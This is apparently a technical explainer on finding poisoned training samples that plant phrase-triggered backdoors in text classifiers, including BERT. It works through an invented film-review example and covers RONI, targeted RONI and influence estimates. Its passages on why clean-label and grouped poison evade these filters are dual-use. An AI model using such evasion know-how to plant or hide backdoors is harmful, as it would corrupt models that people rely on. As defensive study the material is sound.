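# Finding poisoned training samples: label audits, n-gram monitoring and rejection on negative impact against phrase-triggered backdoors

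## How a phrase in the training data becomes a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In a text model, the trigger can be a word or a short phrase. A film-review classifier with a backdoor classifies ordinary reviews about as well as any other classifier, but it labels a scathing review positive if the trigger phrase appears anywhere in it. An attacker can plant this behaviour without access to the model by slipping samples into the data that somebody else will train it on.

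Data poisoning is the general term for such tampering. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies it by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error rate on all inputs, while targeted poisoning makes the model err on a few specific inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model err when the input contains a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input.

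Getting samples into a training set is often easy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone can leave text on the web for a scraper to collect, or send messages to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users. Some defences change the training procedure, and others inspect the finished model. The earliest defence is to look for poisoned samples in the dataset and remove them before any model learns from them.

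### How a model learns a shortcut

A text classifier learns from samples that each pair a text with a label. The simplest kind gives every word or phrase a numerical weight. It adds up the weights of the words and phrases in a review and converts the sum into a probability p that the review is positive. Training goes through the samples one at a time and corrects the weight of every word and phrase in each. In logistic regression, the standard model of this kind, the correction is proportional to y − p, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one.

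The word "dull" appears mostly in negative reviews, so most corrections lower its weight, while the occasional "never dull" raises it a little. When a phrase occurs only in reviews labelled positive, y is always 1 and p is somewhat less than 1, so every correction raises the phrase's weight. Only a general penalty on large weights, if there is one, can lower it. With enough such samples, the phrase's weight can exceed the combined negative weight of all the words in a paragraph of complaints.

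Neural networks take word order and context into account and have no single weight for a phrase, but they show the same tendency. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the trigger as a spurious correlation, a simple feature that accompanies a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In its example, approving reviews that contain the token "mb" are labelled negative. The share of negative labels among "mb" reviews becomes very high, and a model can predict the labels of those samples from the token alone. Such correlations can also arise without an attacker. The paper cites models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, which learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contained words like "nobody" or "never".

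Such a feature is also called a shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a shortcut as a feature that works well on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but badly on inputs of a different kind. With a backdoor, the attacker sends those inputs.

A model often relies on a shortcut even when the rest of the text is enough to determine the label. In an experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a linear model relied on a shortcut that was right about nine times in ten, although it also had access to a feature that predicted the label perfectly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small two-layer network, the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

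*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) comes closer than either result to showing what happens when a phrase is in only one sample out of hundreds. It used film reviews that paired an actor's name with one verdict. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite verdict. The effect was still significant at 0.1%, and some of it remained when the name occasionally appeared in training reviews with the opposite verdict.

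### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker in this setting can only add or alter a small part of the training data. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) specify that the attacker doesn't know the model's structure or the training algorithm and cannot interfere with the training. This assumption is still usual. *SCR* (2026), a paper on poisoned images, assumes a malicious data contributor who has no control over the model or its training. By contrast, checks on the dataset cannot help a company that outsources training to a dishonest contractor, because the company never learns which data the contractor used.

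The defender has the complete training set and trains the model, but knows almost nothing about the attack. In *BadLLM-TG*, a defence for text classifiers, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not know which samples are poisoned, what the trigger is, or which label the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present (the target label). In *TraceGuard* (2026), the defender filters a set of captioned images before training, without knowing whether any of them are poisoned.

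Proposals differ in what else the defender is assumed to have. In *SCR*, the defender also has a small set of labelled samples that are certain to be clean. A defender can keep such samples out of training and measure the model on them as a validation set, which some checks require.

### Fifty reviews among ten thousand

Suppose the defender has 10,000 honest film reviews, half positive and half negative. An attacker adds 50 more, all labeled positive and all containing the phrase "silver heron ledger", which occurs in no honest review. The poisoning rate, or the share of all training samples that are poisoned, is 50 out of 10,050, just under 0.5%. The share of positive labels rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to raise suspicion.

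The 50 texts can take two forms. In the dirty-label version, they are plainly negative, such as a review describing a film as a tedious waste of an evening, but they contain the phrase and are labeled positive. In the clean-label version, they are mildly positive, such as a review describing a film as pleasant enough and worth a rainy afternoon, so a careful annotator would accept the label.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) notes that dirty-label poison is obviously mislabeled once somebody inspects it closely. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean-label poison gets through inspections that would expose a changed label at once, though its own experiments are on images.

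Clean-label poisoning creates a weaker link between phrase and label than dirty-label poisoning does. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) explains that the text already fits the target label, so the model is less likely to associate that label with the trigger. The phrase's weight rises in proportion to the correction y − p. If the rest of a dirty-label review gives p = 0.05, the correction is 0.95. If the rest of a clean-label review gives p = 0.7, the correction is only 0.3, and it soon shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. In the dirty-label review, only the phrase can account for the label, so training keeps increasing its weight until it offsets the complaints in the rest of the text. Fifty clean-label reviews may therefore produce only a weak backdoor where 50 dirty-label ones produce a working one.

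Many experiments use invented tokens such as "cf", "mb" or "tq" as triggers, which honest reviewers almost never write and a reader would find odd. "Silver heron ledger" is instead a rare but natural phrase, made of ordinary English words, that could be the name of a product, a shop or a prop in the film. Each word may well appear in both positive and negative honest reviews, so only the sequence is new.

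However, new sequences are also common in clean data. Kirci and Gursoy give an average length of 234 words for reviews from the film site IMDb. At that length, 10,000 reviews contain about 2.3 million three-word sequences, counting repeats, and a great many of them occur only once or twice. Some names in clean data are also tied to the positive label as perfectly as the trigger phrase is, for example when the first dozen people to mention a new product all like it.

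### Measuring the attack and the filter

Two numbers describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model gives the attacker's target label. Kirci and Gursoy count only inputs whose true label differs from the target label, because labeling a positive review positive is no evidence that the trigger worked. If a researcher inserts "silver heron ledger" into 1,000 negative test reviews and the model labels 800 of them positive, the attack success rate is 80%. A model without a backdoor would also score above zero, since any classifier mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones.

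Dai and Chen ran an experiment very close to the dirty-label example. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word, on 10,000 IMDb reviews, half of them positive. The poisoned samples were negative reviews that contained an innocuous sentence about having watched a film and carried the label positive. They tried three such sentences, tested each on 300 triggered reviews and averaged over five runs:

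| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | not applicable | 84.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 57.5–78.4% | 83.6–84.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 82.0–95.5% | 84.0–84.4% |
| 500 | 5% | 98.6–99.7% | 84.1–84.3% |

A model with 84.5% accuracy would mislabel roughly 15% of negative reviews even without a backdoor, if its errors fall evenly on both classes. Even the weakest of these backdoors has a success rate far above that. Clean accuracy barely changes and is no lower with 500 poisoned samples than with 50, which suggests that most of the small drop is noise between training runs.

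The same pattern appeared in a newer model under much heavier poisoning. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of a set of short film reviews used to train BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model. Without a defence, accuracy on clean inputs was about 91.5%, and the attack succeeded on 96% of inputs with a rare-word trigger and 99% of those with a sentence trigger.

Clean test data do not normally contain the trigger, so a backdoor has little effect on measured accuracy. If one review in a validation set of 2,000 honest reviews happened to contain the phrase, the backdoor could cause at most one error, lowering accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. This makes a backdoor hard to notice, because developers judge a model by its accuracy and would recheck the data only after a sudden drop. Indiscriminate poisoning eventually causes such a drop. The defender cannot measure the attack success rate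 instead, because doing so requires the trigger.

The false rejection rate of a filter for poisoned samples is the share of clean samples it discards, and the false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned samples it lets through. If a filter discards 240 of the 10,050 reviews, 40 of them poisoned, it has let through 10 of the 50 poisoned reviews, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and discarded 200 of the 10,000 honest ones, a false rejection rate of 2%. Even at that 2% rate, five out of every six discarded reviews are honest. Overall accuracy is a useless measure for such a filter because one that discards nothing is right about 99.5% of the samples and misses every poisoned one.

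He and colleagues consider false acceptance a much more serious error than false rejection, and tolerate more false rejections to reduce it. The example supports this, because the 10 poisoned reviews that remain are about 0.1% of the filtered data, and actors' names already had a significant effect at that frequency in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. But Han and colleagues require a filter to defeat the attack, preserve the model's accuracy and discard little data, and they note that discarding most of the data achieves the first but sacrifices the other two.

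The defender doesn't know the trigger phrase or the target label, so they need checks that can be applied to any sample. In a label audit, people or a model check whether each text has the right label. N-gram monitoring counts how often each sequence of n consecutive words occurs with each label, and flags sequences whose labels are far from the dataset's usual mix. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) discards a sample if adding it to the training data makes the model perform worse on a validation set.

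## Rejecting samples that lower accuracy: RONI from 2008

RONI came out of research on spam filters, which learn from incoming mail, so any sender can add to their training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They considered an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on everyone's incoming mail. In their scenario, the attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and the attacker's messages are always labelled as spam in training.

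The messages really are spam, so they are clean-label poison and a label audit would not catch them. Nelson and colleagues instead looked at how much each message damaged the filter.

### How a few messages mislead SpamBayes

SpamBayes learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Let S and H be the numbers of spam messages and legitimate messages ("ham") in the training mail, and let S(w) and H(w) be the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw spam score of w is

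P(w) = H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w))

If the training mail is half spam and half ham, this is simply the share of messages containing w that are spam. A word that has appeared only in spam scores 1, even if it has appeared only once. To avoid such hasty verdicts, SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s determines how many messages it takes to outweigh x. To classify a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from the neutral 0.5 and combines their scores into one. By default, a message with a combined score of up to 0.15 is classified as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

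Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 50 of the spam messages and 200 of the ham. Its raw score is 0.2. If 101 more spam messages arrive that all contain "invoice", the score rises to 0.43. If those messages also contain a client's surname that has occurred in five ham messages and no spam, the surname's score rises from 0 to 0.95. The scores of rare words are much easier to change than those of common ones because few of the original messages contain them.

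Nelson and colleagues tested two attacks that make the filter block legitimate mail. In the dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of different words, so training on it raises the spam score of almost every word that legitimate senders use. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail after 101 such messages, with words taken from Usenet (an early network of discussion groups), were added to an inbox of 10,000. The attack is conspicuous because of its volume. At 204 messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

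The focused attack targets one expected message. The attacker sends emails containing words they expect that message to include, such as the names of a rival bidder and its products. In a test on 20 target messages, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets. The attack affects other mail much less, so the user has little reason to suspect the filter.

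### Measuring what each message does

RONI tests every incoming message before the filter learns from it. With the settings of the 2008 paper, the procedure for a candidate message is as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the initial pool of mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters and count how many more errors the second one makes.
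4. Repeat with fresh draws until there are five results, and average them.
5. Discard the candidate if the average shows a significant loss.

The training sets are tiny because one message among 21 can change a filter enough to measure, while one among 10,000 changes it very little. But honest messages also have large effects on a filter trained on so few.

Nelson and colleagues tested the procedure on 105 dictionary-attack messages, 15 for each of seven variants, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on any one of the dictionary messages reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between these two figures rejects all the dictionary messages and none of the ordinary spam.

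The test was small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. About half of the 50 validation messages were ham, so 4.4 is more than a sixth of the ham, which is a lot of damage for a non-attack message to do. They saw the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 only after the experiment and did not try a threshold on new mail. Zero false alarms among 120 messages is compatible with an actual false rejection rate of up to about 2.5%. The test included no ordinary ham, so it did not measure how much legitimate mail RONI would discard.

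RONI could not tell the focused attack's messages from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explained that a dictionary message affects all kinds of mail, including the mail already in the pool, while a focused message affects one future message, which may not resemble anything in the pool.

### The larger test of 2010

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues repeated the experiment with more mail and a proper threshold. They used training and validation sets of 100 messages each and measured the effect on ham and spam separately. To set the threshold, they first ran the same test on a calibration set of 50 messages from the initial inbox. They then rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations below the median effect in that set.

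In mail without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. If the effects followed a normal distribution, only about 0.3% of honest messages would fail one of the two comparisons, so honest messages evidently do serious damage more often than that distribution predicts. With the rejected messages removed, the filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on ham but rose from 80% to 87% on spam. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some honest messages do the filter more harm than good.

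The results under attack confirmed those of 2008. In each case, the attacker's messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000:

| Attack | Ham classified correctly without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed (target messages only) | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, all words guessed (target messages only) | 0% | 21% |

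RONI rejected every dictionary message, each more than five standard deviations from the median. It rejected only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Barreno and colleagues think that the more complete messages do more measurable harm because they share more words with other mail. Rejecting a quarter of them gave little protection, because a 1% attack on this inbox is about ten messages, and the seven or eight that remained still kept most targets from being recognised as ham.

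### A weight multiplied by zero

A phrase-triggered backdoor, like the focused attack, harms inputs that do not exist yet. For a linear classifier, we can determine exactly how much of that harm RONI can measure.

Take the 10,000 honest film reviews and the 50 poisoned ones that contain "silver heron ledger". Written out, a linear classifier's score for a review v is

score(v) = b + w₁·c₁(v) + w₂·c₂(v) + …

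Each c is the number of times a word or phrase occurs in v, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier labels the review positive if the score is above zero. RONI trains the classifier with and without a candidate review, which changes each weight by some amount Δw and the constant by Δb. The score of a validation review therefore changes by

Δb + Δw₁·c₁(v) + Δw₂·c₂(v) + …

If v does not contain "silver heron ledger", the count for that phrase is zero, and so is its term in the sum, whether the candidate raised the phrase's weight by 0.1 or by 10. The backdoor is in that one weight, which does not affect any prediction on the validation set.

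A larger validation set helps very little. If honest reviewers use the phrase once in every 100,000 reviews, a validation set of 500 reviews has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing it. The defender would need about 300,000 validation reviews for a 95% chance of at least one use, and a single use could add at most one error.

Some attacks that spare most inputs are easier to detect. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy on one subgroup of its inputs. In an experiment with IMDb reviews and BERT, wrong labels on one group cut accuracy within it by about 51 percentage points, while accuracy on other reviews fell by at most one point. The experiment divided the reviews into 100 groups, so an average group would supply about five of 500 validation reviews. The paper suggests that a diverse and carefully annotated validation set might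 expose such an attack if the defender knows which groups are at risk. For a backdoor, the group at risk is the set of reviews that contain the trigger phrase, and the defender doesn't know the phrase.

The zero-count argument is exact only for linear models. In a neural network, words share parameters, so training on the phrase could change the score of a review that does not contain it. This change is usually small, as it was for Dai and Chen's LSTM.

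### What the rest of the review gives away

The other words in a poisoned review do occur in the validation set, and RONI may catch a dirty-label review through them. For the review that calls a film a tedious waste of an evening, the correction was 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises the constant and the weight of every word in the review by 0.095. The score of a negative validation review that contains both "tedious" and "waste" then rises by 0.285. Its predicted label changes if its score was between −0.285 and 0, which means the classifier already gave it at least a 43% probability of being positive.

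Few reviews are that close to the boundary. If the filter is trained on only 20 reviews, there may be enough close reviews for the drop in accuracy to show, and RONI might then reject the candidate. It would have rejected the same review without "silver heron ledger", because the label is wrong. Checking labels directly would also find this error, with no retraining.

A clean-label review has the right label. Training on it raises the weights of words like "pleasant" and "worth", as any mildly favourable review would. Accuracy on the validation set is as likely to improve as to fall, so RONI would reject such a review only by chance. At the false rejection rates that Barreno and colleagues measured, it would discard around 300 of the 10,000 honest reviews, and there is no reason to expect a higher rate among the 50 clean-label ones.

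Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI may reject the first examples of a new type of spam, even when users label them correctly, because these examples look unlike earlier spam and more like some of the ham. A defender who lowers the threshold hoping to catch backdoors will lose more such samples.

### Validation data the attacker has not touched

RONI compares two models on labelled data, so its result depends on the quality of that data. If the attacker's samples get into the validation set, they can reverse the result. A random draw of 500 from the 10,050 reviews contains on average about 2.5 poisoned ones, all labelled positive. That is roughly 500 times as many uses of the phrase as 500 honest reviews would contain. A classifier that has learned the backdoor matches these labels, so each poisoned training review appears to improve accuracy.

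Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, demonstrate this reversal in a small simulation. They generated 200 honest data points and 30 poisoned ones from a single source, trained a logistic regression on half of the data and evaluated it on the other half. With poisoned points in both halves, accuracy was 82%. When they removed the poisoned points from the training half only, the decision boundary moved close to the true one, but measured accuracy fell to 78% because the evaluation half still contained poisoned points. When they removed the source from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%.

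A defender can avoid this by having trusted people write or check the validation samples. Checking 500 reviews is feasible, but checking enough to represent a rare phrase is not. A defender who could check 300,000 reviews would do better to check the 10,050 in the training set.

### The cost of retraining

RONI trains new models for every sample it tests. This increased training time about a hundredfold in the unoptimised experiments of Barreno and colleagues. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) compares defences for regression models, which predict a number instead of a label. On a housing dataset, RONI took 15.69 seconds on average. TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits the model to the samples with the smallest errors, took 0.02 seconds and gave far more accurate models. The attacks in that paper used points that resembled the honest data, and RONI can only identify outliers with a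 high impact on the model.

Fifteen seconds is manageable, but larger models take longer to train. With the 2008 settings and the same five draws for every candidate, the film-review example requires five baseline models and five more for each of the 10,050 reviews, just over 50,000 in all. Linear classifiers trained on 20 reviews take almost no time to train. If the defender measured the effect on a fine-tuned BERT instead, at one minute per training run, the check would occupy a machine for 35 days.

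Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, propose a filter for models that learn continuously from a stream of data. They say RONI inspired the filter, but it works without retraining. It rejects a sample if the current model gives the sample's label a probability below a threshold. They tested a threshold of 0.1 against an attack that made a classifier of handwritten digits confuse sixes and nines. The attack raised the error between the two digits from 12% to 25%, and the filter completely prevented the increase.

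In the example, this rule would reject the dirty-label review, whose label has a probability of 0.05, and accept a clean-label review whose label has a probability of 0.7. It takes little compute because it checks the label with a model instead of measuring the sample's impact. Collinge and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each class, since an attack on particular classes may barely change the overall error.

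### Testing samples in groups

A single poisoned sample may do too little harm to measure, even when a hundred together do a lot. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns that such samples may evade both RONI and a targeted variant that measures a sample's effect on one chosen input.

Baracaldo and colleagues address this problem by testing samples in groups. They assume that the defender has a trustworthy record of each sample's source, such as a sensor, a credit card or a Twitter account, and that the attacker controls only some of these sources. The defender trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the samples from one source. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted set, the defender discards the whole source and goes on to the next. This takes one comparison per source, so 10,050 reviews from 400 accounts would require 400 comparisons.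 But these models are much larger than RONI's because each is trained on nearly the whole dataset.

When no data can be trusted, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's samples at random between training and evaluation. To test a source, they leave its samples out of both halves so that it cannot influence its own evaluation. This works only because the record links a source's samples in one half to those in the other.

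In a test with 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned, the attack reduced the accuracy of a support vector machine (in its simplest form, a linear classifier) by about 20%. Group testing needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it removed the poison almost perfectly. RONI with a calibrated threshold did poorly even with more than 280 trusted points.

Mistakes also do more harm when samples are tested in groups. When each source supplied 50 points and the attacker controlled 10% of the sources, accuracy was 85.8% without a defence, 89.0% with RONI and 83.4% with group testing. When the attacker controlled 30% of the sources, group testing reached 73.0% and RONI reached 50.6%, hardly better than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute group testing's bad results to false positives, which discard a lot of honest data at once. Their rule probably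 contributes, since it drops a source if accuracy improves at all without it, leaving no margin for noise.

All of this concerns poison meant to reduce overall accuracy. Suppose all 50 "silver heron ledger" reviews come from one account and the defender tests them together. No validation review contains the phrase, so its weight doesn't affect validation accuracy, however many poisoned reviews have raised it. The damage from the other words doesn't simply add up either. All 50 reviews contain the phrase, but only some contain "tedious", so training raises the phrase's weight fastest. Once that weight alone is enough to make the poisoned reviews positive, the corrections shrink towards zero for every word in them, and "tedious" keeps nearly the weight it got from honest reviews. The 50 reviews together can therefore harm ordinary predictions less than 50 mislabelled reviews with nothing in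 common.

Dai and Chen's results fit this explanation, since 500 poisoned reviews lowered clean accuracy no more than 50 did. Grouping would help in another way if the defender had an independent reason to distrust the account that posted the reviews. If the attacker had spread the 50 reviews over 50 accounts, each group would contain a single review, and grouping would have no advantage over testing reviews one at a time.

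### Recent tests against backdoors

Few published experiments seem to have tested RONI against a backdoor. One that did is Špác's bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), which studies support vector machines that classify software as malicious or harmless. Špác's filter, L2-RONI, combines RONI with a faster filter, L2, to reduce cleaning time. He tested it on two malware datasets against three attacks: labels flipped at random, a "furthest-first" attack that selects which labels to flip, and a backdoor. In the abstract, he reports high resilience against furthest-first flipping, even at higher poisoning rates, but makes no such claim for the backdoor. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that RONI can stop one.

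A second recent experiment measured the quantity RONI depends on, though it did not use RONI itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing and tested the classifiers on 2,000 clean images. They compared random wrong labels with a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of the image. In the digit images that corner is normally black, so its pixels have a value of zero, much like the count of a phrase absent from a review.

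For logistic regression on the digits, wrong labels on 5% of the training images reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. With 5% backdoor poison, the classifier got one more test image right than the clean model did, and the attack succeeded on 98.6% of triggered images. At a poisoning rate of 20%, accuracy fell by 7.1 points with wrong labels and 0.25 with the backdoor. The largest loss from any backdoor was 3.3 points, for a linear support vector machine on the clothing images at a rate of 20%, which is 40 times the rate in the film-review example. These figures measure the effect of all the poison together, whereas RONI has to detect the effect of a single sample.

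## Measuring a sample's effect on a known failure: targeted RONI and influence estimates from 2017

RONI misses a phrase-triggered backdoor because it measures harm on reviews that don't contain the phrase. If somebody has noticed an input on which the backdoor worked, the defender can measure harm on that input instead. Suppose a user reports that the film-review classifier labelled a scathing review positive, and the review contains "silver heron ledger". The defender knows the correct label but not which words caused the error, and has to find the training reviews responsible for it.

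### Targeted RONI

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* adapts RONI to this task under the name targeted RONI. The defender starts with the failed input, its correct label and a list of thresholds in decreasing order. For each training sample, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw several small random subsets of the training set, leaving out any samples already rejected. Use only subsets from which a classifier learns to label the failed input correctly.
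2. Add the candidate sample to each subset and train a new classifier on each.
3. Classify the failed input with all the new classifiers.
4. Reject the candidate if the share of classifiers that now get the input wrong is above the threshold.

After testing every sample, the defender moves to the next lower threshold and tests the remaining samples again. This removes the most damaging samples first, and the defender then looks for subtler ones in a cleaner dataset. As in the original RONI, the subsets must be small enough for one sample to affect the result.

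In the film-review example, a random subset of 20 reviews has about a 10% chance of containing any of the 50 poisoned ones, so a poisoned candidate is usually the only review in its subset with the phrase. If one poisoned review is enough to make the classifier label the failed review positive, targeted RONI will reject the candidate. If it takes three, each of the 50 will usually pass when tested alone, even though together they plant a working backdoor. The first step makes this worse because it excludes subsets in which other poisoned reviews have already caused the error.

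The paper tested both versions of RONI on attacks that each aimed to make a classifier mislabel one particular input. It counted an attack as repaired if the classifier labelled that input correctly after the filter had removed samples. Performance is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a share of the score that the classifier reached on clean data:

| Classifier | Average poisoned samples per attack | Repaired by RONI | Repaired by targeted RONI | Performance after targeted RONI |
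|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 77 | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Data breaches at organisations | 18 | timed out | 20% | 96% |
| Software exploits, predicted partly from tweets | 7 | 0% | 40% | 67% |

The paper's own attack evaded targeted RONI more than half the time on all three classifiers. The malware figures cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished running. Targeted RONI did best against the attack with the fewest samples, where each sample had to have a larger effect, but in that case it also reduced the classifier's performance by a third.

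On the malware classifier, targeted RONI found more of the poison than plain RONI, but both missed most samples with a small individual effect. An appendix reports that lowering the threshold caught steadily more poisoned samples but also discarded more clean ones. The paper did not run either version on its image classifier because each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks.

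### Estimating the effect without retraining

In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed a way to estimate a sample's effect from a single trained model. Their method, influence functions, approximates how much the loss on a chosen input would change if one sample had not been in the training set. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives a label a low probability. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, write the estimate as

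I(z, t) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training sample, n is the number of training samples, and t is the failed input paired with the model's label for it, "positive". The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each model parameter changes. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how the parameters would move if z were removed. They move furthest in directions where the change barely raises the loss on the other samples. Multiplying by ∇L(t) converts this movement into a change in the loss on the failed input. A high positive score means that the model would be less confident in its wrong answer without z.

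The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. These assumptions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but not for deep networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a language model with 125 million parameters, that is about 16 quadrillion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, does without the Hessian. When a model takes a training step on sample z with learning rate η, its parameters change by −η∇L(z). The loss on t then falls by approximately η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over the course of training:

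TracIn(z, t) ≈ Σ η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(t)

In practice, a defender saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at several points in training and calculates the product for every training sample at each checkpoint.

### The words that two reviews share

For logistic regression, the product has a simple form. The gradient for the weight of a word or phrase is (p − y) times the number of times it occurs in the review, so

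∇L(z) · ∇L(t) = (y − p for z) · (y − p for t) · Σ c(z)·c(t)

The sum runs over all words and phrases, but only those that occur in both reviews can contribute. The score therefore depends on what the two reviews have in common and on how far the model's predictions still are from their labels. To keep the numbers small, we can leave out the constant, along with very common words such as "the".

At a checkpoint early in training, the model might still give the failed review only a 20% probability of being positive. The calculation uses the model's final label for that review, so y − p is 0.8. For the dirty-label review about a tedious waste of an evening, y − p is 0.95. If that review and the failed one share only "silver heron ledger", the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. For the clean-label review about a pleasant film for a rainy afternoon, it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

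An ordinary validation review doesn't contain the phrase. If it shares no other words with the dirty-label review, the score is exactly zero. If it is a negative review that also contains "tedious", and the model gives it a 10% probability of being positive, the score is 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.095. Most validation reviews don't contain "tedious", so the dirty-label review's average score over the validation set is close to zero, even though it stands out when scored against the failed input.

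Honest reviews can also score high against the failed input. For example, a positive review might describe a film as never dull and not a waste of anyone's time, and the model might give it only a 30% probability of being positive. If the failed review contains both "dull" and "waste", the honest review scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12, higher than any poisoned review. The calculation gives a shared rare phrase no more weight than a shared common word.

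The Hessian in Koh and Liang's formula corrects for this. In logistic regression, if the model is about equally confident about all the reviews containing a word, the Hessian's entry for that word is roughly proportional to the number of those reviews in the training set. A phrase in 50 reviews then has a tenth of the curvature of a word in 500, so the inverse Hessian gives the phrase ten times the weight. If we ignore interactions between words, the dirty-label review would rise from 0.76 to 7.6 and the clean-label one from 0.24 to 2.4, relative to 1.12 for the honest review.

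### Samples that the model has learned too well

By the end of training, the model has learned the backdoor, so the poison's gradient is almost zero. The model may give the dirty-label review a 98% probability of being positive and the failed review 90%. The product of the gradients is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The honest review, whose label the model still gives a probability of only 40%, scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.12, or 60 times as much.

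Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty and demonstrate it in a deliberately easy experiment. They trained 30 neural networks to tell frogs from airplanes in 10,000 images, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing on handwritten digits. Networks trained with them always classified a zero as an airplane, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. But none of the four standard estimators they tried, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the ordinary images.

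TracIn did better than influence functions because it also uses the early part of training, when the loss on the zeros was still high. But its original version scores a sample only at the training steps that used it. The typical loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so two identical images could get very different scores just because they were used at different steps. Scoring every sample at every checkpoint avoids this.

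Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length. The score then measures only how closely the directions of two gradients match, so the model's confidence about a sample no longer lowers that sample's score. In the frog experiment, renormalisation increased the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25. This area reaches 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method flags.

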